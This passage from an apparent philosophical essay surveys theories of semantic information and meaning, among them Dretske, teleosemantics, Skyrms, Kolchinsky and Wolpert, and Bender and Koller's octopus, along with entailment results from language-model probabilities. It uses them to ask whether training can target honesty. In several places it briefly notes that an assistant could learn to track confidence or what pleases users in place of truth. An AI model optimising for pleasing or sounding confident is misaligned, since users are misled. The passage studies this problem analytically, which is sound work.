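Other critics object to the truth requirement itself. Medeiros collects several of their arguments:

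- James Fetzer pointed to false theories, such as the phlogiston theory of burning, that helped science along.
- Andrea Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini argued that biologists and cognitive scientists need to describe misinformed animals, whose misinformation affects what they do.
- Nir Fresco and Michaelis Michael argued that people process true and false messages in the same way.
- Thomas Ferguson constructed a version of the liar paradox, "This sentence carries no information", which is true if it carries none and so would carry some.
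- Björn Lundgren showed that separating "being information" from "being informative" deals with contradictions without requiring truth.

Floridi usually replies to useful falsehoods by saying that the information lies in some true part of them. Medeiros objects that the ideal gas model is false of every real gas but indispensable in physics, and that nobody can extract a separate true part from it. This seems right, though much of the dispute is about how to use the word "information", and a designer can require truth as an extra standard however she uses the word. It matters more to her that Floridi's measure needs the actual situation as an input. Floridi assumes complete knowledge of the system described, and the designer's markers lack that knowledge when they cannot check facts.

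### Requiring certainty

Fred Dretske wanted to explain how a physical signal, such as smoke or a fuel gauge, could have content even if nobody interpreted it. Isaac (2017), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, gives the condition that Dretske proposed in 1981. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ only if

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r) = 1,$$

and only if this holds because of some law and not by coincidence. Dretske's added ingredient is therefore lawful dependence.

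The problem with a lower threshold, such as a probability of 0.9, is that a signal could carry the information that a tank is full and the information that its valve is shut without carrying the information that both are true. The probability of both could be 0.81, which is below the threshold.

But a threshold of 1 rules out error, because a signal can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. Damp grass can smoulder and smoke without burning, and in a world where this happens, the probability of fire given smoke is below 1. On Dretske's condition, even smoke from a fire in that world doesn't carry the information that there is a fire. At most, it carries the information that there is either a fire or smouldering grass.

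This leads to the disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor pressed. Someone who glimpses a small dog at dusk may think "cat". We want to say that the thought means *cat* and is mistaken. But if small dogs sometimes cause the thought, what reliably accompanies it is *cat or small dog*, and if that is what the thought means, it is true. The content widens to include the cause of every apparent mistake, so none counts as a mistake. The designer's labels have the same problem. If her markers apply "honest" both to honest answers and to dishonest ones that sound confident, the label carries at most the information that the answer is one or the other.

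Dretske tried to allow for error by distinguishing a learning period from what follows. While a child learns the word "cat", a teacher makes sure the child applies it only to cats. This fixes the word's content, so later uses can be wrong. Fodor objected that no sharp line separates the two periods. He added that if the child would have called a small dog "cat" had one turned up during the lessons, the child was never learning a word for cats alone. Developers who train a model on carefully checked examples and then release it rely on a similar distinction, and face a similar question about the examples they left out.

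Ruth Millikan proposed the looser condition that the correlation has to be perfect only within a region of space and time. On her account, animals succeed by keeping track of such regions. Isaac regards this as gerrymandering, because the theorist draws the region to exclude cases where the correlation fails.

Fodor's own solution relies on how a thought's causes depend on each other. Dogs cause "cat" thoughts only because cats do, but cats would still cause them if dogs did not. The thought means whatever its other causes depend on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Fodor then had to account for thoughts about bunyips, creatures of Australian legend that have never caused a thought because they do not exist. He did so by basing the dependence on laws about what would happen if there were bunyips, rather than on actual causes.

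By his test, the label "honest" means what the designer intends. Her markers call confident answers "honest" only because they take them to be honest, so the mistaken labels depend on the correct ones. But this dependence concerns what the markers would do in other circumstances, and the data set records only what they did. A model trained on it could learn to pick out either honest answers or confident ones.

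### Giving signals a function

The function of a heart is to pump blood, so a heart that stops is failing at its function. Isaac notes that the disjunction problem pushed philosophers towards applying this idea of function to content. The resulting theories, known as teleosemantics, go back to Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) summarises a version in which a trait carries semantic information if natural selection favoured it because, in the past, it correlated with particular states of the environment.

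Their example is a frog that snaps its tongue at small black spots. Ancestral frogs that did this caught flies and left more descendants, so the state that a black spot produces in the frog refers to flies. If someone flicks a lead pellet past the frog and it snaps, it has made a mistake. The state refers to flies even if the probability of a fly given a black spot is well below 1, because its content depends on what it did for the frog's ancestors and not on everything that can cause it now.

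But selection history supports several answers about the signal's content. In the ponds where frogs evolved, the target of each useful snap was small, dark and moving, and it was also a fly and food. Millikan looks at the mechanisms that use the signal, such as swallowing and digestion. These helped the frog only when the target was food, so she takes the content to be roughly *frog food*. Karen Neander looks instead at what the visual mechanism evolved to detect, which gives *small, dark, moving thing*. On that reading, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly. Fodor argues that natural selection cannot distinguish between properties that always occurred together.

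Nicholas Shea's later version, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), allows functions to come from more sources. He bases them on outcomes that a system produces robustly in varied conditions and that have been stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by helping the organism to persist. A network trained on feedback can therefore have functions without having evolved. Content comes from the correlations or structural similarities that explain how the system achieves those outcomes. This requirement rules out many incidental correlations, but two properties that always coincided during learning may explain the system's success equally well.

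Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that the evolutionary version applies only to things natural selection has shaped, which leaves out designed organisms and non-living systems. They also object that it makes content depend on the past, so two physically identical systems could represent different things. Shea's version answers most of the first objection but still makes content depend on the past.

### Signals and their receivers

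Brian Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), used simple games to study how signals get content. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an act. Both gain if the act suits the state. At first the signals mean nothing, but successful pairings become more frequent, and the players can end up with a working code. With two states and two signals, there are two perfect codes, which differ only in which signal goes with which state, and early luck may decide which one the players adopt. The signals' content therefore depends on the history of play as well as on the payoffs, which determine only which act suits each state.

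For Skyrms, the content of a signal is how it changes the probabilities of the states:

$$\left\langle \log_2\frac{P(w_1\mid s)}{P(w_1)},\ \log_2\frac{P(w_2\mid s)}{P(w_2)},\ \dots \right\rangle$$

This list, or vector, can tell apart the two systems that mutual information could not. When the system that obeys 90% of the time turns left, the probability that the designer said "left" rises from 0.5 to 0.9. With "left" listed before "right", the content of that turn is $\langle 0.848, -2.322\rangle$. For the system that does the opposite 90% of the time, the content of a left turn is $\langle -2.322, 0.848\rangle$. Averaging the entries of either vector, weighted by the new probabilities, gives 0.531 bits, the mutual information in both cases. Isaac makes the general point that averaging erases the particular content and leaves only an overall amount.

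Isaac goes further, arguing that Shannon's theory contained a semantics all along. Alan Turing and his colleagues at Bletchley Park developed much the same mathematics as Shannon, but they used it to work out what enciphered messages meant. They used the same log ratio that appears in the vector to measure how strongly one event is evidence for another. A theory that already assumes a joint probability for every pair of events needs nothing more to collect these ratios for each event. Isaac holds that the result counts as a semantics because it gives each event one definite object that covers everything the event indicates. The relation between an event and its meaning also has a direction, since smoke means a change in the probability of fire, but that change does not mean smoke.

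His evidence comes from John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy, who in 2007 represented words by counts of the words around them and tested the results on tasks such as choosing synonyms. The best representation was this vector with every negative entry replaced by zero. The unmodified vector did worst, which Isaac attributes to small samples that made rare pairings look nearly impossible. The results support something close to his theory, but these vectors describe what words indicate about other words, and Isaac says this is not the same as what the words conventionally mean about the world.

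Error is again hard to explain. Smoke from damp grass raises the probability of fire, and on Isaac's account that is all it means, so it is not mistaken when there is no fire. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. The content of the flash includes a raised probability of a predator as well as of a mate, and both changes match the actual frequencies, so the flash is not false, even though one would like to call it a lie. Skyrms called such signals half-truths.

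Isaac suggests that real error might arise when the frequencies change. Shannon's theory assumes stable frequencies, so that long-run counts reveal the underlying probabilities. If a signal acquired its content under one set of probabilities and occurs under another, the change it conveys no longer matches the world. Isaac leaves the details to future work. The idea fits a familiar problem in machine learning, in which correlations a model learned in training no longer hold in data unlike its training data.

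Philosophers also disagree over whether the vector is the right object. Peter Godfrey-Smith considered using the new probabilities themselves and doubted that anyone needs to choose a single candidate. And because the vector exists wherever there are stable correlations, every event has content, whether or not any receiver uses it. Skyrms and Isaac accept this. The designer must therefore say which states she cares about before she can use the vector to find the content that matters to her.

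### Correlations that help a system to persist

Kolchinsky and Wolpert count a correlation as meaningful only if the system would be worse at staying in existence without it. They want the goal to come from the system itself. If an economist says that news of tomorrow's share prices is valuable to a trader, the economist has supplied the goal, and they object that such information has meaning for the observer who assigns goals and not for the system. Their procedure works as follows:

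1. Divide the world into a system, $X$, and an environment, $Y$. Choose a timescale, and specify the probability of each combination of starting states.
2. Choose a viability function, which measures how well the system is persisting. They use the negative of the entropy of the system's state at the end. An organism has few ways of being alive compared with all the ways its atoms could be arranged, so one whose state is highly uncertain is probably dead.
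3. Run the system and environment forward from the actual starting probabilities and calculate the viability.
4. Scramble the starting correlations completely by replacing $p(x,y)$ with $p(x)\,p(y)$. Each part keeps its own probabilities, but neither carries information about the other. Run everything forward again under the same dynamics. The drop in viability is the value of the information.
5. Scramble the correlations partially. A function $\phi$ sorts the environment's states into groups, and $p(x\mid\phi(y))$ replaces $p(x\mid y)$, so that the system has information about the group but not about the state within it. Repeat this for every possible grouping.
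6. Among the groupings that leave viability unchanged, find the one that preserves the least mutual information. The bits it preserves are the semantic information, and the rest are meaningless to the system. The content of a system state is the probability that this grouping gives to each state of the environment when the system is in that state.

Swapping rocks between fields hardly affects how long they last, so rocks have almost no information of value. Birds that have hidden food for the winter would die more often if someone moved them to random forests, so their memories have high value. If an animal has one bit about which of two places holds food and 1,000 bits about things that never affect its survival, the procedure scrambles those 1,000 bits and keeps the one about food.

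In a worked example, an agent stands in the middle of five places in a row. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent starts out knowing exactly where the food is, which amounts to $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. It can eat anything at most one place away, so if the food is in one of the three middle places, it can eat immediately. The agent therefore does just as well without distinguishing those three. Merging them leaves groups with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, which makes 1.37 bits of semantic information. About 59% of what the agent knows is meaningful in this sense.

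The account allows for a kind of misrepresentation. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better if its correlations with the environment were scrambled, so its information has negative value. The sign of the value distinguishes this bacterium from a food-seeker with the same mutual information. The number of semantic bits doesn't, because it counts every bit that affects viability in either direction. But the value is defined over a whole range of starting states, so it cannot identify one false memory in an otherwise well-informed bird.

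Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that the scientist still chooses the viability function, and that negative entropy is an imperfect choice, since a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy. They defend it by arguing that almost any goal requires a system to keep existing. Content can also be ambiguous. If an animal knows of two food sources and has time to reach only one, scrambling its information about either one may do no harm, and the procedure gives two equally good answers. A harder problem is that much of what people know has no effect on their survival. If scrambling someone's knowledge of chess openings left her chances of survival unchanged, that knowledge would count as meaningless to her.

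An external goal is not a defect for the designer, because she wants the assistant to pursue the meaning she intended. If developers keep the assistants that users like and retire the others, information about what pleases users is what counts as meaningful to an assistant. Information about the truth would count only where the truth affects whether users are pleased.

### What each account would ask of a training objective

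A designer would have to add each ingredient to the training target in a different way, and each leaves a different gap between the target and the designer's idea of honesty.

| Added ingredient | What training would need | How the assistant could still fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states | A map from each answer to the states it rules out | Bold answers score better than true ones |
| Truth | A record of the facts that each answer concerns | True statements, chosen selectively, can mislead |
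| Lawful certainty | Labels that never mark a dishonest answer "honest" | One mislabelled type of answer changes what the label carries |
| Function | Feedback that rewards honesty even where it conflicts with sounding confident | Properties that always earned the same reward remain tied |
| Change in probabilities | A list of the states that matter, and stable links between answers and those states | The links may change once people start using the assistant |
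| Persistence | Conditions in which only honest assistants survive | Anything else that helps survival becomes meaningful too |

How hard these requirements are to meet depends on the subject. A proof checker can easily establish whether mathematical answers are true, but nobody has an equivalent for medical advice or for a summary of a political argument. Tests in which honesty and confidence lead to different answers would partly satisfy both Dretske and the teleosemanticists because they remove a rival explanation of the labels, but the designer has to think of that explanation first.

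Accounts based on function or persistence also distinguish what a system represents from what its designer meant. If the designer's markers rewarded confidence, a teleosemanticist could conclude that the assistant's internal state correctly represents confidence. That would accurately describe the designer's mistake, but she would still have to correct the feedback.

Adriaans, in *A critical analysis of Floridi's theory of semantic information*, questions whether the mathematical definitions of information need to be enriched with a less formal notion of meaning. On that view, a developer could keep ordinary cross-entropy and rely on the data for content. Whether text holds enough content would then be an empirical question.

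Communications engineers who do want to transmit meaning have built an explicit place for it. In the model of Gholipour, Schaefer and Fettweis (2025), in *Semantic Communication*, a message $M$ leaves its meaning $W$ uncertain until the context $Q$ is known:

$$H(W\mid M) > 0, \qquad H(W\mid M,Q) = 0.$$

"Football", for example, names different games in Britain and the United States. An objective built on this model would score whether the receiver recovers the intended meaning, so someone would have to supply that meaning. Gholipour and colleagues show that a receiver whose codebook is a shifted copy of the sender's can decode every message correctly and still misinterpret it.

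## How meaning shapes the statistics of text

People choose words to express what they mean, and their choices create patterns in which sentences follow which. Next-token training scores a model only against these patterns. A perfect predictor would reproduce them exactly, so its probabilities would contain any information about meaning that the patterns contain. Researchers disagree about how much information that is.

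### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language, chiefly what the speaker intends to communicate. A language model's training data contain only forms. They hold that forms alone carry too little signal for a learner to work out what speakers intend or what sentences conventionally mean. If these premises are right, training on more text won't enable a model to learn meaning.

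Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it repeats praise that B has used before. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say that the octopus would fail here, because a useful answer has to connect words with things.

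The octopus story combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about meaning. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" But *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that current models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and it retells the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. One can still ask whether the octopus's word "coconut" refers to coconuts, but its predicted failure to help A is no longer evidence that it doesn't.

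Two further thought experiments involve no conversation. In one, a model sees all the Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but never a program's inputs and outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model sees a large amount of English text and many unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect them, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller say the tests are ridiculous, which is their point, because the training data lack what the tests require. The second test is less hopeless than it looks, since Schnaus and colleagues recovered broad categories by matching images to captions without any paired examples, though they often missed the details.

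Bender and Koller also concede that a learner could get partial grounding from the tests programmers write to specify what a piece of code should produce, if the learner's developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. The question is then how much of the meaning the learner could recover from such clues.

### What assertions reveal

A programmer who writes `x = 3` may follow it with `assert x == 3`, which stops the program unless the two sides are equal. Programmers usually write assertions that they expect to pass, so the text of a program contains evidence about what its expressions mean. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) asks how much a learner could work out about meaning from an unlimited supply of this evidence. The learner can pick any two expressions and any surrounding code, and ask whether the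 expressions have the same value there. It must turn each expression into a stored representation. A second program, which cannot ask questions, must then decide from two representations and the surrounding code whether the expressions have the same value.

The learner can always succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it legitimately appears, as in plain arithmetic. To represent `2+6`, it searches a fixed list of all possible strings, shortest first, for one that equals `2+6`. The first match is `8`, so it stores the position of `8`, as it does for `5+3`. The search always ends because the expression itself is somewhere in the list. The positions show only which expressions are equal, so they would stay the same if the values were relabelled.

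Variables can make meaning impossible to recover. Suppose a family of programming languages contains a constant `M`, which may be any whole number or infinity and which differs from one language to the next. Each program picks a number `n` and prints either the value of `n < M` or `True`. The learner can ask whether these two expressions are equal for various values of `n`. If `M` is infinite, the answer is always yes, but the learner would get the same answers if `M` were one more than the largest `n` it had tried. It stores the same representations in both cases, so they must be wrong for larger values of `n` in one of them. No algorithm can avoid this, so recovering the meaning is uncomputable for the family as a whole, even though anyone who knows `M` can run every program easily.

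This result is a weaker case against learning from text than it sounds, because it requires perfect answers in infinitely many contexts. If `n` never exceeds a million, a learner can find where the answers change in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. Without such a bound, even someone who ran the programs instead of asking about them would be stuck, because any finite number of runs fits both possibilities, so the theorem describes a limit on finite evidence in general. Merrill and colleagues prove nothing about natural language, but they expect it to be harder than code, if anything, because a word like "that" can depend on surroundings the text does not record.

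### Deriving entailment from probabilities

Ordinary prose contains few explicit assertions of equality, but its writers have habits too. They mostly say what they believe and avoid repeating information they have just given. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, used these habits to derive a test for entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible state of the world where the first is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

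They begin with an artificially simple speaker, who picks sentences at random from all those she believes. Let $n(w)$ be the number of sentences true in state $w$, and let $[x]_w$ be 1 if $x$ is true in $w$ and 0 if it is false. The probabilities that she says $x$ and then $y$, or says $x$ twice, are

$$p(xy)=\sum_w p(w)\,\frac{[x]_w\,[y]_w}{n(w)^2}, \qquad p(xx)=\sum_w p(w)\,\frac{[x]_w}{n(w)^2}.$$

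If $x$ is "I have two cats", the second sum covers every state in which she has two cats. If $y$ is "I have a cat", the first sum covers the states in which she has two cats and has a cat. These are the same states, so the sums are equal. If $y$ were "My cats are orange", the first sum would be smaller because it would exclude the states with cats of other colours. For this speaker, $x$ entails $y$ exactly when $p(xy)=p(xx)$.

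Real people do not pick truths at random. The second model is a speaker who tries to be informative and brief, as Grice's later work on conversation said people do. Having said $x$ in state $w$, she says $y$ with probability

$$p(y\mid x,w)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\alpha\, I(y\mid x;w)-c(y)\big).$$

Here $c(y)$ is the cost of saying $y$, such as its length, and $\alpha$ sets how much she cares about being informative. $I(y\mid x;w)$ is the information that $y$ adds for a listener who has already heard $x$. It is the log of the factor by which $y$ raises the listener's probability for the true state, the same log ratio that Skyrms used for the content of a signal. The test then follows in four steps:

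1. Suppose $x$ entails $y$. A listener who has heard $x$ learns nothing from $y$, so $I(y\mid x;w)=0$. Apart from a factor that depends only on $x$ and the state, the probability of $y$ now depends only on its cost.
2. Stopping also tells the listener nothing new. Comparing the two options cancels the shared factor, which leaves $\dfrac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})}=e^{\,c(\text{end})-c(y)}$.
3. Text does not show the cost of $y$ directly, but saying $y$ twice is always redundant, so the same reasoning gives $\dfrac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})}=e^{\,c(\text{end})-c(y)}$.
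4. The two ratios are therefore equal whenever $x$ entails $y$, and the following score is zero:

$$S(x,y)=\log\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})}-\log\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})}.$$

A writer has as little reason to add "I have a cat" after "I have two cats" as to write "I have a cat" twice. Invented counts show how the score separates three possible continuations.

| Next sentence | Times it follows "I have two cats", per 5,000 texts that stop there | Times it follows itself, per 5,000 texts that stop there | Score |
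|---|---|---|---|
| I have a cat. | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| One is orange. | 1,000 | 100 | 2.3 |
| I don't have a cat. | 1 | 100 | −4.6 |

The 2022 paper also claimed the converse, that a score of zero guarantees entailment. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) report an erratum to that claim in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* A sentence that nearly contradicts $x$ can also score zero, because it is highly informative in the few states that allow both and ruled out in all the others, and these effects can average out.

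Apart from such cases, a perfect predictor of these speakers' text would encode which of their sentences entail which others, even without labels or access to the world. This counts against Bender and Koller's premise if the meaning of a sentence includes what follows from it. For example, the designer could use the entailment test to find out whether "this answer is honest" entails "this answer leaves out nothing important" as people use the words. If it does not, ordinary usage is looser than what she means. But the test recovers only relations between sentences, and these would stay the same if the possible states were relabelled. It can show that "two cats" is narrower than "a cat", but it does not connect either phrase to cats.

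Merrill and colleagues also prove, more generally, that a perfect predictor's probabilities determine any relation of meaning, provided that whenever two interpretations disagree about the relation, some text is more likely under one than under the other. Almost any realistic speaker should satisfy this condition, since what people mean affects what they say. However, the proof does not give a method for extracting the relation, and the right method depends on how the speakers turn meanings into text.

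Applying the entailment test by counting sentences is also impractical. Merrill and colleagues estimated that four-word sentences would need about $10^{10}$ training sentences, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Each extra word multiplies the requirement by about 21, so ten-word sentences would need about $10^{17}$. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the test relies on $p(yy)$, the probability that someone says the same thing twice in a row. Such repetition is so rare that a model can get its probability badly wrong with little effect on cross-entropy. In a toy language with three possible states and seven utterances, a simple model that predicts each utterance from the previous two separated entailed pairs from the rest better than raw counts did. Merrill and colleagues doubted that neural language models could separate them in English.

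### The sign comes out reversed

The 2024 study found that language models' probabilities could distinguish entailed from non-entailed sentence pairs, though with an unexpected result. Merrill and colleagues computed the score for sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. Four of their data sets, RTE, MNLI, WaNLI and ANLI, cover many kinds of inference. Others isolate a single construction, such as "and" and "or", "all" and "some", numbers, or passive sentences. The probabilities came from the smallest and largest public versions of GPT-2, OPT, Llama 1, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat. To avoid choosing a cut-off, the team measured how often the score put a random entailed pair and a random non-entailed pair in the right order, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

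The score distinguished the two kinds of pair better than chance on the broad data sets, and better than a baseline that used only sentence length. Models that predicted web text more accurately also did better at this. Pythia-12b's performance rose during training, with a sharp increase on three of the data sets after about a billion tokens. Next-token training thus produced probabilities that reflected entailment, although no one had trained the base models to detect it.

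But entailed pairs scored higher on all four broad data sets, whereas the theory predicts that they should score lower because a redundant sentence should be less likely than an informative one. The reversal persisted when the researchers removed contradictions, which the theory predicts should score lowest of all, so contradictions did not cause it. When the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to weight the four log probabilities in the formula, the weights mostly had the reversed signs too. The predicted direction worked better only for some constructions, notably "and" and "or".

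A reversed score is as informative as a correct one, like the system that always disobeys the designer. Merrill and colleagues could tell which direction the scores ran because people had labelled the pairs. Without those labels, someone who trusted the theory would have mistaken many entailments for non-entailments.

### Why people repeat themselves

The researchers suspected that real writers are more redundant than the theory allows, so they looked for sentences that the preceding five already entailed. They kept only the cases on which two trained classifiers agreed, then removed mistakes by hand.

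| Source | Sentences entailed by the preceding five |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.24% |
| Books | 0.27% |
| Reuters news | 0.38% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.50% |
| Yahoo Answers | 0.82% |
| Multi-News articles | 1.88% |

Merrill and colleagues put the rate at no more than roughly 1 in 100,000 for a speaker who always avoids redundancy. They assume the speaker could always have said something equally long and much more informative. However, their expression for the rate, $e^{-10}$, is about 1 in 22,000, which is still about fifty times lower than the rate in Wikipedia.

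About 44% of the entailed sentences they examined repeated something for emphasis or clarity. For example, one reviewer complained that his beer came with a lemon in it, then added that it was a lemon and not an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. A diner listed what was wrong with some oysters and concluded that they were disappointing. A Wikipedia passage about an extinct animal ruled out the alternatives and then stated the remaining classification.

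These rates are low, but they could still reverse the test, because it compares one particular entailed sentence with one particular sentence that is not entailed. There are vastly more sentences of the second kind, so a given entailed sentence can be more likely than a given one that is not, even if most sentences people write say something new.

Merrill and colleagues tried two explanations. The first was that people repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. If so, repeating the opening sentence several times before applying the test should remove the effect, because the listener would have taken it in by then. When they tried this, the reversed test worked even better. The second was that an explanation makes its conclusion easier to state and follow, so the effort $y$ requires depends on what came before it. If $\Delta(x,y)$ is the amount by which $x$ reduces that effort,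 the score gains an extra term, $\Delta(x,y)-\Delta(y,y)$. This could raise the scores of entailed pairs above the others, since sentences that entail a conclusion often explain it. This account is tentative. It leaves unexplained what determines the reduction in effort and why "and" and "or" behave differently, and Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the models' errors in estimating probabilities could have caused the reversal.

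Inferring meaning from the statistics of text therefore requires a correct theory of why people write what they write. The same problem arises with facts about the world. People rarely mention that a dog has four legs because everyone knows it, so anyone who used the frequency of a phrase to estimate the frequency of what it describes would underestimate how many dogs have four legs. A predictor can match the text without such a theory, but a designer needs one to decode what the writers meant from the predictor's probabilities. If her theory is wrong, her results can be consistently backwards.

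### Whether a language model's states refer to anything

Entailment links sentences to each other but doesn't explain how any of them connects to the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols. Language models compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of symbols, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the same problem arises for vectors. The question is whether a vector can be about dogs or uranium without a human to interpret it.

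Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the internal states of language models can be grounded. People use "grounding" for several things, including links between words and sensory images, links among words, and the shared understanding that speakers build up in conversation. In their view, only reference, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, bears on the grounding problem. In the published version of their paper (2026), they take two conditions for reference from teleosemantics. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have been selected for carrying that information.

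They argue that the first condition holds because the writers of the training text interacted with the world, which shaped what they wrote. A model trained on the text is linked to the world through those writers. Many human thoughts depend on similar chains. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it.

For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If developers reward accurate answers, the internal states that help produce those answers survive because they carry information about the world. They also argue, more cautiously, that prediction alone may be enough in restricted domains. A model trained to predict legal moves in a board game, for example, may develop states that track the positions of the pieces because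 this improves its predictions. On this account, cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Even a model that receives images needs a history in which states were selected for carrying information about more than pixels.

The fine-tuning argument conflicts with Bender and Koller less than it seems. They exempt systems whose training data include information beyond form, and ratings for accuracy plausibly qualify. They also define meaning by communicative intent, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models have intentions or understand anything. The two pairs disagree directly only about models trained on prediction alone, the case about which Coelho Mollo and Millière are least confident.

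One objection to the uranium comparison is that someone who learns about uranium from a book already knows from experience what metal, weight and heat are, whereas all of a language model's links to the world pass through other people's words. In a blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that this complete dependence is a substantial difference from the biological case. They reply that the problem is whether a state has meaning of its own, not how it acquired that meaning. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes a position in between. It holds that any reference in a language model derives from human practice, and that the useful question is how that practice becomes stable numerical structure inside the model. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

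Other critics reject the whole approach. One reader commented on the blog post that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding more causes and effects changes nothing. This objection doesn't address a claim that avoids the word "understanding". Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, raises a stronger objection. Engineers adjust a simple industrial controller until its internal states guide it successfully, so those states seem to refer to things for the same reasons as a language model's. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller has some minimal content. Reference would then be a modest achievement, and showing that a system had it would be weak evidence that the system had learned an idea as complicated as honesty.

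Even if a model's states refer, they need not refer to what the designer has in mind. Markers who reward confidence may select a state that represents confidence. Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that training could give a model's states contents that match no human concept. An assistant's states might then track real features of the world without referring to what the designer calls honesty.

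## What next-token predictors learn and miss

A model's loss on a text is the sum of the bits it needs for each token, and every bit counts the same. Suppose an engineer's report on a bridge is 1,000 tokens long and a model needs an average of 2 bits per token, or 2,000 bits in total. Near the end is the sentence "The bridge is not safe to open." If the model gives "not" a probability of one half, that word adds 1 bit to the loss. Using the engineer's measurements to predict "not" with certainty would remove that bit, reducing the loss by 0.05%. Learning the engineer's habits of phrasing would reduce the loss by ten times as much if it saved a hundredth of a bit on every token.

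Knowledge lowers the loss according to how much it reduces surprise, regardless of how much it matters to a reader. Training may still teach a model to predict words like "not" correctly. If one such word appears in every thousand tokens and predicting it correctly saves one bit, the total saving over a trillion-token corpus is a billion bits. A large model that has already learned spelling, grammar and stock phrases has few easier ways left to reduce its loss. Experiments are needed to show how well models learn this in practice.

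### The detective story

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022) that good prediction requires understanding. He gave the example of a mystery novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page. An attentive reader can narrow the next word down to two or three names, so a system that predicts the name well must, in his view, have grasped something significant about the plot. He added that understanding is a "nebulous concept", whereas anyone can measure how well a network predicts.

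He had given an earlier version in Scale AI's *What's Next for AI Systems & Language Models* (2021), citing early evidence from a small network that OpenAI had trained to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. One of the network's internal units came to track whether a review was favourable.

The argument is sound for a predictor that gets the name right, but the loss gives little weight to that name. If four suspects are equally likely, the name adds 2 bits to the loss. A novel of 100,000 tokens at 2 bits each has a total loss of 200,000 bits, so the name accounts for 0.001% of it. A model can therefore predict novels very well on average while guessing at the ending. It can also beat chance without using the clues, by learning that the culprit in this genre is rarely the first suspect.

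Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that a mystery novelist never has to solve the mystery, since she can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards. They designed a small experiment based on this difference between writer and reader. A program created a random table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another, using eight symbols, and generated a sequence of 512 symbols from it. The training text contained the sequence and only part of the table. The program could generate the sequence by looking up probabilities, but a good predictor also has to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. A transformer, the standard type of network for language models, learned to do both, and its loss fell to the level that the two strategies together allow.

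In a harder version, the missing information was part of the starting state of a process that is easy to run forwards and probably very hard to reverse. The computation needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number of missing bits. Prediction can thus teach a model to make inferences that the writer never made, provided they don't take too much computation. This gives some support to Sutskever, who disputed the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance. Sutskever argued that one could ask a good enough predictor what a person of exceptional insight would do.

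### A model that tracks a robot

Programs make a better test than novels because their meaning is exact. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) used Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. Their version had five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Before each program, the training text showed five starting grids and the five grids the program turned them into, but never the grids in between. They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch to predict this text.

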